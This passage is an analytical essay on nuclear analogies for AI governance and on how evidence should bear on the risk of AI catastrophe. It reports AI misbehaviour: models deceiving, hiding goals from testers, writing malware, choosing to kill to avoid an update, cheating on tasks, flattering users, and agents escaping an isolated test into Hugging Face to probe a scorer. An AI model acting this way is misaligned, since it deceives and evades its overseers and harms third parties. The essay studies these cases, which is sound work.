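At *k* = 0.9 the total is 10, and at *k* = 0.99 it is 100. As the team added layers of uranium and graphite, its instruments recorded more and more neutrons. The team plotted a quantity that fell towards zero as the count rose, and from this could predict which layer would make the pile self-sustaining.

AI developers can test a model before they build a more capable one, but nobody has found an equivalent of the neutron count that shows how close a system is to causing a catastrophe. Uranium behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. If an AI system could recognise a test and change its behaviour, good results would be weaker evidence of safety than neutron counts, though that possibility is not evidence that the system has harmful goals.

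The number of decision-makers affects whether deterrence could work. Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on mutual assured destruction. Each government would know that its rivals could attack its AI infrastructure if it tried to dominate them with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every intellectual task. This deterrence would require rivals to notice a dangerous project in time and to agree on which projects are dangerous. A government that misjudged its rival's progress might attack too early or too late.

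### Which nuclear policies could work for AI

Hatz argues that many uses of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons do not require close similarity, though critics often say the two are too different for it to be useful. Nuclear history supplies theories of deterrence and arms races, examples of failed policies, and precedents for bold proposals that might otherwise seem naive. Even learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI can be useful.

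This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but a warning from that history applies to AI only if the same cause is present. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz cites a study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the proposal because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A country that is behind in AI could easily have the same suspicion, whatever the technical differences, so this lesson probably applies. But this is only one case, and nobody can know whether a fairer plan would have succeeded.

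Governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling uranium and plutonium, and several authors in Hatz's review want to control advanced computer chips in the same way. The two cases are similar in that training the most capable models takes many chips, which few companies make. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. A trained model can also be copied, and someone who steals one needs only enough chips to run it, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain the uranium. Controls on chips might therefore slow the first development of a dangerous model but do much less to contain it afterwards.

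Some authors compare AI to nuclear power instead of nuclear weapons. They propose that AI companies, like reactor operators, should have to show that their risks are below a set limit. The principle carries over easily, but the risks are harder to calculate for AI. Reactor analysts can use failure records for valves and pumps, while AI companies have no comparable records for most of the failures that people fear.

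### The argument over the analogy in 2025 and 2026

Experts and officials regularly compare the arrival of superintelligence to the birth of the atomic bomb, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Those who accept the comparison disagree about what follows from it. In Foreign Policy, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) argued that AI should be compared to nuclear weapons, not electrification. He cited similar systemic risks and need for coordination, as well as early years of brinkmanship and inadequate institutions.

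Others have used the comparison to argue about who should control AI. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic was in a public dispute with the US government over military use of its models. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, imagines that a private company had built the atomic bomb. The company offers President Truman bombs with a switch that disarms them over cities, but keeps bombs without that restriction for itself. Torenberg argues that if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is right that AI is like a nuclear weapon, critics of government control must explain why anyone else deserves that power.

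The technology analyst Ben Thompson made a similar argument. As Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* summarises it, the US government is democratically elected and Anthropic is not. Gruber (2026) read Thompson's column as a case against rule by corporations, but reported that the journalist Nilay Patel had read the same passage as "a full-throated case for fascism".

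Torenberg's conclusion depends on how closely AI resembles a nuclear bomb. Private companies did much of the work on nuclear weapons in the 1940s. DuPont built and ran the plant that made the plutonium for Trinity, but the government owned the plutonium, which had no ordinary customers. An AI model can help plan an air strike and also help a student with an essay. The comparison therefore supports government control over military decisions better than it supports government control over everything a model does. It also gives no reason to think a government could keep a dangerous system under control better than a company could.

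Other writers reject the comparison. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it "conceptually flawed" as a basis for policy because AI is a general-purpose technology. The article argues that the comparison raises false hopes of stopping models from spreading and puts too much emphasis on weapons. Siegler says it may be time to stop using the analogy, and gives as one example Amodei's comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A 2024 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* found the differences more significant than the similarities, because tens of companies and countries are developing AI. It recommended that governments focus on norms for responsible behaviour and study attempts to control cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons.

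These are strong objections to copying nuclear non-proliferation. A country that gives up nuclear weapons can still have electricity and medicine, but one that gave up advanced AI might lose many of the technology's benefits. The objections are much weaker against the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, since a technology can have many peaceful uses and still be dangerous. If AI is dangerous, the danger is harder to control because many companies and countries are developing it.

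CISAC's article argues that AI is better compared with nuclear winter than with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. It warns that the usual comparison, with a sudden attack, could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race. Nuclear winter is the better comparison for harms that would build up through a long chain of effects, but would be a poor guide to an AI attack that happened within hours.

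## What counts as evidence for or against an AI catastrophe

Comparing AI with nuclear weapons cannot show how likely an AI catastrophe is, so the evidence has to come from AI systems themselves and from arguments about how they work. Critics say that people who expect a catastrophe hold a theory that no observation could count against. They are partly right, and we can use Bayes' rule to work out which part of the criticism holds.

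### The demand for a testable theory

In a 2023 essay on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z, Marc Andreessen called the fear of extinction from AI unscientific. "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" he asked. He also asked how anyone would know that danger was near. He said people usually answered that he couldn't prove it wouldn't happen. Andreessen thinks that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

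His own position fails the test he sets. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* lists his estimate of the risk as 0%. No evidence can change an estimate of exactly zero, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero.

Nobody could provide direct proof of an AI catastrophe, since an experiment that ended in extinction would leave no one to observe the result. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask for something more reasonable in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the answer because they founded the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Their paper responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will end up with preferences very different from ours. Once these systems are more powerful than people,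 Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

Barnett and colleagues accept that it would be unreasonable to ask for a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but they argue that a theory about what training does to AI systems should make predictions about the systems companies train now. They call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or predict that systems this capable would be easy to make friendly, and later claimed that their theory had always allowed for both.

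A theory can be hard to test and still be true, so the difficulty of testing is mainly an objection to great confidence. Cosmos Institute puts Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of extinction at roughly 95 to 100%. Someone who started at 10% would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 171 to reach 95%, but only 2.25 to reach 20%. A vague theory with a few suggestive observations might justify moving to 20%, but hardly to 95%.

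### Friendly behaviour in weak systems

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour today is weak evidence of what an AI system wants. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the book's website, they compare a system that deeply wants to help people with one whose strange drives happen to make it helpful in ordinary conditions, though it would prefer a very different world. Both would behave well in an ordinary conversation, because companies train their models until they do. They also point out that a model can play a grizzled sea captain without becoming one.

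Some writers use human evolution to argue that behaviour can change when a system gains power. Prehistoric people were good at passing on their genes, which evolution had selected them to do. Their descendants invented birth control, and birth rates fell sharply. An observer who had watched only the prehistoric people might have concluded that humans wanted as many children as possible.

The book also describes a gap between "before", when an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it. A system that understood its position would have a reason to behave well while people could still retrain it. In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that people tend to die as a side effect if AI systems do not care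 about them at all and use the world's resources for their own ends.

Barnett and colleagues object that this reasoning could make any kindness look sinister. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be trying to poison everyone. Most possible reasons for sharing cookies may not be generous, but nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

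A coworker who means to poison us and one who doesn't are equally likely to bring cookies, so seeing the cookies doesn't change the odds of a poisoning. We eat them because we already know that coworkers almost never poison each other. We have no similar record of AI systems that were strong enough to take over and chose not to. The example therefore shows that friendliness is not a sign of hidden malice, but we can't use it to decide how suspicious to be at the start.

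One of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments has a weakness. They say that most possible goals that would lead an AI system to play a friendly role would have terrible results if the system pursued them hard enough. But counting possible goals does not show how likely each one is, because training makes some goals much more likely than others.

### What a test result can change

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain kind of AI system has harmful goals. She then tests a system of that kind. The figures in this table are invented.

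| Test | Chance of a failure if the theory is true | Chance of a failure if it is false | Credence after a failure | Credence after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 1% | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| A failure the theory specifically predicts | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| A rare but telling failure | 5% | 0.1% | 93% | 19% |

Ordinary conversations with an AI don't provide evidence for or against a catastrophe, however many there are, because we would expect the same behaviour whether or not the risk is real. But if the theory that AI poses a catastrophic risk predicts a specific failure in advance, and a test does not find it, that is strong evidence against the theory.

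Yudkowsky and Soares have a fair point about the last row. A harmful system would usually pass this test, so a pass is only slight evidence of safety, while a failure would be alarming. But if the analyst ran 100 such tests and the system passed them all, her credence would fall from 20% to about 0.2%, provided the tests were independent. A defender of the theory could reasonably object that they would not be independent if the system could recognise every test, but would then have to explain why a system that recognises tests so reliably would ever fail one.

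A general rule follows from this arithmetic. Before a test, the average of the two possible later credences, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the present credence. In the middle row, a failure has a 32% chance overall and a clean result 68%, and

0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 5.9% = 20%

If a failure would raise someone's credence in an AI catastrophe, a clean result must lower it, even if only a little. A person breaks this rule by treating sabotage by an AI system as proof of bad goals, and good behaviour as proof that the system is hiding them. If the claim that weak systems may conceal their goals is used this way, no result can count against the theory.

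Barnett and colleagues stress that millions of people use AI systems every day, in situations the training data never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. How much this counts depends on how well a harmful system could hide. If it gave itself away in one conversation in 1,000, it would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 conversations without doing so. Hiding perfectly for that long takes skill, so everyday use is better evidence about models that make clumsy mistakes than about a future system that could plan carefully around its observers.

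Someone who can predict an outcome can usually predict something on the way to it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth, for example, can say where telescopes will find it next month. This weakens the argument some people use to defend a theory without early predictions, which is that an outcome can be easier to foresee than the path to it. A beginner can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without being able to predict any of its moves, but the beginner could also expect to be losing pieces by the middle of the game.

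### The failures Yudkowsky and Soares cite

Yudkowsky and Soares do not rest their case on a perfectly hidden danger. They say that the way to tell deep helpfulness from strange drives is to look at unusual and high-pressure situations, and they cite six sets of cases:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, tried to write self-spreading malware and left itself secret notes.
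- In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine of ten models acted out a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks, and one user reported that it apologised and then cheated again.
- xAI's model Grok made violently antisemitic statements.
- ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
- Several chatbots encouraged users' delusions.

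Yudkowsky and Soares find cases where a model feeds a user's delusions especially informative. A model can explain, when asked, that feeding a person's psychosis is harmful, and still feed it hours into a conversation. They admit they can only speculate about the reason. The model may have trouble applying what it knows in a different context, or it may be pursuing something other than the user's welfare. Either way, a correct answer to an ethics question is poor evidence of how a model will act.

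Barnett and colleagues reply that all six behaviours are human and not alien, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. They add that such behaviour is rare. The disagreement is partly about which theory the cases count against. The cases are good evidence against the claim that companies can easily make AI reliably nice. They are much weaker evidence for strange drives, because the simpler explanation, that models trained on human writing pick up human faults, also predicts cheating and flattery.

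Other examples on the same page fit the human explanation less well. Two models talking to each other may drift into gibberish, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares chose their examples after the events, so they could pick ones that fitted. A list of predicted failures with no human counterpart, published before the next model's release, would be a much better test.

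Even if an AI had human-like motives, that might not be reassuring. A reader who replied to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that a person who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous, because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's. Barnett and colleagues could answer that training gives developers more control over a model than a parent has over a child, but that answer would rely on a claim about training rather than on AI's resemblance to people.

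The number of known failures also depends on who looks for them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Claude appears so often in their list because Anthropic is the only company that sets up the relevant laboratory tests. Whether or not they are right about the other companies, a company can have a clean record either because its models are safe or because it ran few tests.

### From today's systems to stronger ones

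A test of a current model is a component test, and its value for predicting a catastrophe depends on how much a more capable system would resemble that model. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that lessons from language models may not carry over, because an AI system might rewrite itself or a new method might replace language models. This is possible, but it would mean we can infer little about superintelligence from either friendly behaviour or blackmail in current models, which weakens their own evidence as much as their critics'.

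Barnett and colleagues expect the lessons to carry over because technologies usually improve in small steps. Engineers made cars and aircraft safer by releasing versions, watching for problems and fixing them, and developers have used the same process to make language models much more obedient since GPT-1. There is a wide range between a powerless system and one that could take over the world. They place Microsoft in this range because nobody could easily shut it down, but it could not conquer the world. AI systems in this range would make mistakes that people could see and correct.

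Yudkowsky and Soares compare gradual AI progress to raising dragons. Slow growth makes no difference if the dragons all wait until they are mature to attack. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody knows how dragons mature, since there are none. The analogy is still useful, because gradual progress helps only if moderately capable systems fail visibly, revealing bad goals before a system is strong enough to act on them.

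The two sides also disagree about whether evolution is a good model of training. Barnett and colleagues point out that natural selection can act only on genes, which contain none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, which developers use to train neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. They think it is closer to how a brain learns, and give the example of a person raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest, who will probably condemn it too. This is a good reason to expect developers to have closer control than evolution had, but it does not show that the control is close enough, since people raised in the same culture can still differ greatly in what they do with power.

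Another reader on the forum argued that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, so a logical argument must count as evidence even when nobody has observed the behaviour. He added that when researchers produce it in a laboratory, critics dismiss the setting as artificial, although the point was only to show that the behaviour is possible. He is right that a laboratory result can refute a claim of impossibility. But an argument needs nearly certain premises to show that something is 95% likely rather than just possible. If an argument depends on five independent premises that are each 90% likely, the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

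### Capability, disposition and safeguards

Evidence about AI catastrophe becomes easier to weigh if we ask which part of the path it tests. For a disaster in which an AI system acts against people's wishes, a rough formula is

risk = chance that a system is capable of it × chance that a capable system would attempt it × chance that safeguards fail to stop the attempt

Capability evidence is about what a system can do, while disposition evidence is about what it tends to do when it has a choice. A safeguard failure shows that a barrier did not hold, whatever the system was trying to achieve. The three are connected because a more capable system may also be better at hiding its aims and getting past barriers.

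In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They had exchanged messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

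This is strong evidence that AI agents could break into a real company and that a leading developer's attempt to isolate them had failed. The evidence about the agents' disposition is narrower. They crossed a boundary in pursuit of something connected with their test, but METR's account gives no reason to think they wanted to hurt anyone. The attack also didn't test whether they could have killed people, or kept control of computers while their developer tried to shut them down. The 700 agents are much closer to one observation than to 700, because they were communicating with each other.

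Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure, as one of the more plausible risks from AI. An attack aimed at a scorer is close to reward hacking, but it also resembles what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, a system that does harm as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. The incident is therefore weak evidence for either view over the other. It is stronger evidence against Andreessen's assurance that people control AI as they control any other technology.

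In a test the same month, the UK AI Security Institute found that agents took actions on the live internet that nobody had authorized in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions is probably between 4% and 15%. At a rate of 8%, an evaluator who stopped after ten runs would have had a 43% chance of seeing no unauthorized actions.

| Evidence | What it bears on | What it leaves open |
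|---|---|---|
| Models that acted out a killing in an invented scenario | Disposition under pressure | Whether they would do it, or could, in reality |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on programming tasks | Disposition in ordinary use | Whether a similar tendency would lead to serious harm |
| "Jailbreaks", prompts that make a model ignore its rules | Safeguards against misuse | What a model would do without a person urging it on |
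| The attack on Hugging Face | Capability, isolation, and willingness to cross a boundary | Any wish to harm people; ability to resist a shutdown |
| The UK institute's 122 runs | How often agents exceed their permission | How often it happens elsewhere, and how much harm it could do |

How much these results should change an estimate of catastrophe depends on the other factors in the formula. Suppose the attack on Hugging Face raised someone's estimate of the chance that safeguards would fail from 10% to 50%. Their estimate of the total risk would be five times as high. This would be a large change if they thought there was a 10% chance that a capable system would attempt a takeover, but if they put that chance at one in a million, the total risk would still be tiny, and only evidence about the system's disposition could change that.

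Cosmos Institute distinguishes proximate estimates, such as how often a model deceives people in a laboratory, from the ultimate estimate, the probability of extinction. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers put hospital data into models of the disease and checked the models against deaths, but no tested model connects laboratory deception to human extinction. Cosmos Institute therefore wants researchers to focus on claims that evidence could disprove, for example that a particular kind of training will make a model deceptive or that models above a certain level of ability will resist correction.

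This is good advice for choosing experiments, but Cosmos Institute goes too far when it says that no observation could settle a disagreement between credences of 50% and 95%. Two people with those credences would converge after enough results if they had agreed beforehand on how likely each result was under each hypothesis. But people seldom agree on those likelihoods, or write them down before the results come in.

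Barnett and colleagues' theory can be tested the same way. If developers can make AI safe by finding and fixing problems, agents should escape their limits less often, and do less damage, as companies learn from incidents like the one at Hugging Face. If escapes become more serious with each generation despite the fixes, that would count against the theory.

### A low bar for a large disaster

People have to decide what to do before such evidence arrives, and they disagree about who bears the burden of proof. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and attend to present harms. He thinks the editors could not possibly have had the expertise to dismiss the danger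 with the certainty that such a large risk requires.

Price gives the example of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its last launch, the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues argued for hours that cold weather made it too dangerous to fly. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and the engineers' own managers overruled them. Price admits the cases differ, because Boisjoly's team had direct expertise in the parts they expected to fail. Researchers who fear superintelligence are predicting the behaviour of something nobody has built.

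We can make Price's principle more exact by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. On average, a precaution is worth taking if

probability of disaster > cost of the precaution ÷ (loss in the disaster × share of the risk removed)

How likely a catastrophe must be to justify a precaution depends on how much harm the precaution does. Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk of an event that would kill 8 billion people. If the precaution did harm equivalent to 1,000 deaths, it would be worth taking if the event's probability were above about 1 in 800,000. If it delayed new medicines and 10 million people died as a result, the probability would have to exceed 1.25%. The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI would not justify the second precaution, but the AI specialists' 3% would.

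Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights. This standard is hard to apply to AI, which has no obvious equivalent of a flight. A risk of one in 10 million would mean very different things if it applied to each new model, each year or each conversation.

### Pascal's mugging

If tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are large enough, anyone can justify any demand by claiming higher stakes. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You hardly believe him, but he can always name a reward big enough to outweigh your doubt. If you decide by multiplying the reward by its probability, you should hand over the wallet, which seems absurd.

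Narayanan and Kapoor raise a similar worry in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss because it prevents all future lives, preventing it would always be everyone's top priority. Even if we count only people alive today, a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development.

Price answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", so this is not a case of Pascal's mugging. That works for people who accept the forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not, and a disputed 3% cannot prove that the true figure is not one in a billion. But Price needs only modest credence in the forecasts, not proof that they are accurate. Someone unsure which experts to believe, who gives a tenth of the weight to the specialists' 3%, should put the risk at 0.3% or more.

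The Noahpinion essay *my thoughts on ai safety* objects that people can imagine catastrophic consequences for many technologies. Genetic engineering might kill us, or video games might absorb us so completely that we stop having children. Price's principle implies that someone should look into each of these, but a first look can take little effort, and what people find should change how much effort they make next. Evidence that AI agents have already broken out of an evaluation and into a real company is a reason to look harder at AI than at video games.

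### Uncertainty is not safety

Some sceptics argue from ignorance in the other direction. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody could foresee the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels when they were new, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He argued that extinction is only one of many distant possibilities, so we should go ahead. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, whose title refers to the fallacy of concluding that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain.

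Alexander imagines an alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching the Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that would not be a good reason to relax. We also could not justify putting the chance of an attack at 1% by listing it as one of 100 things the aliens might want, because those possibilities need not be equally likely.

Base rates don't settle how likely an AI catastrophe is, because the estimate depends on which past cases are counted. Of perhaps 100 major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none has killed everyone. Alexander counters with about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one. Laplace's rule would give a risk of about 1% based on the inventions and 93% based on the species. Both lists are doubtful evidence, because the fossils do not show that each new species killed off the last, and none of the inventions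 could make plans.

He also warns against treating "no evidence" as evidence of absence. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, before anyone had done the studies. A lack of evidence is reassuring only if somebody has looked in a way that would probably have found the danger.

Alexander errs in the other direction when he says that we should assign a probability of 50% to a statement we are totally uncertain about. On that rule, someone who knew nothing about AI would have to give 50% each to extinction, lasting prosperity and no great change, which adds up to 150%. Ignorance does not justify any particular number. Cowen fairly warns people on Alexander's side that destruction is easier to describe than the ways a society might adapt, so someone who spends years on detailed stories of disaster may become more pessimistic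 without learning anything new.

### Reasons a government can defend

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions because they think a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that limits what people may do has to explain why, unlike a tipster giving odds on a horse race. A ban on releasing powerful models openly, for example, would burden companies and users who might see no reason to believe in the danger.

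Price and these critics are mostly talking about different decisions, so they contradict each other less than they appear to. Price takes the contrast between hospitals and courts from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people who turn out to be well as possible heart attack victims, because missing a real heart attack is worse than a false alarm. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid punishing innocent ones. Funding safety research or testing a model before its release is more like admitting a patient for observation. Forbidding a company to build a model is closer to a court's decision and needs stronger evidence.

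The comparison with a court is limited because a mistaken acquittal does not endanger everyone, while a government that waited for proof beyond reasonable doubt might wait until the disaster had begun. But the government can give the public good reasons for acting without estimating the probability of extinction. It can point to a documented break-in, explain which safeguard failed and require companies to repair it. People who reject every forecast of catastrophe can still accept that argument.

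Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that would help even if the risk were negligible, but these might not be enough if the risk were high. Cosmos Institute suggests ways to act without a single estimate of the risk, such as funding several approaches, preferring cheap, reversible steps and setting thresholds for observable harm. Setting a threshold before a test partly answers Andreessen's question of how we would know that danger was near.

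The test has to be large enough to enforce the threshold. Suppose a government had announced that it would restrict any agent that took unsanctioned actions in more than 5% of runs. The UK institute's result, 10 in 122, is above 5%, but an agent with a true rate of exactly 5% would do at least that badly in about 9% of tests of that size. The government would have to decide, before anyone ran the test, whether the company must show that its agent is below the threshold or the regulator must show that it is above it.
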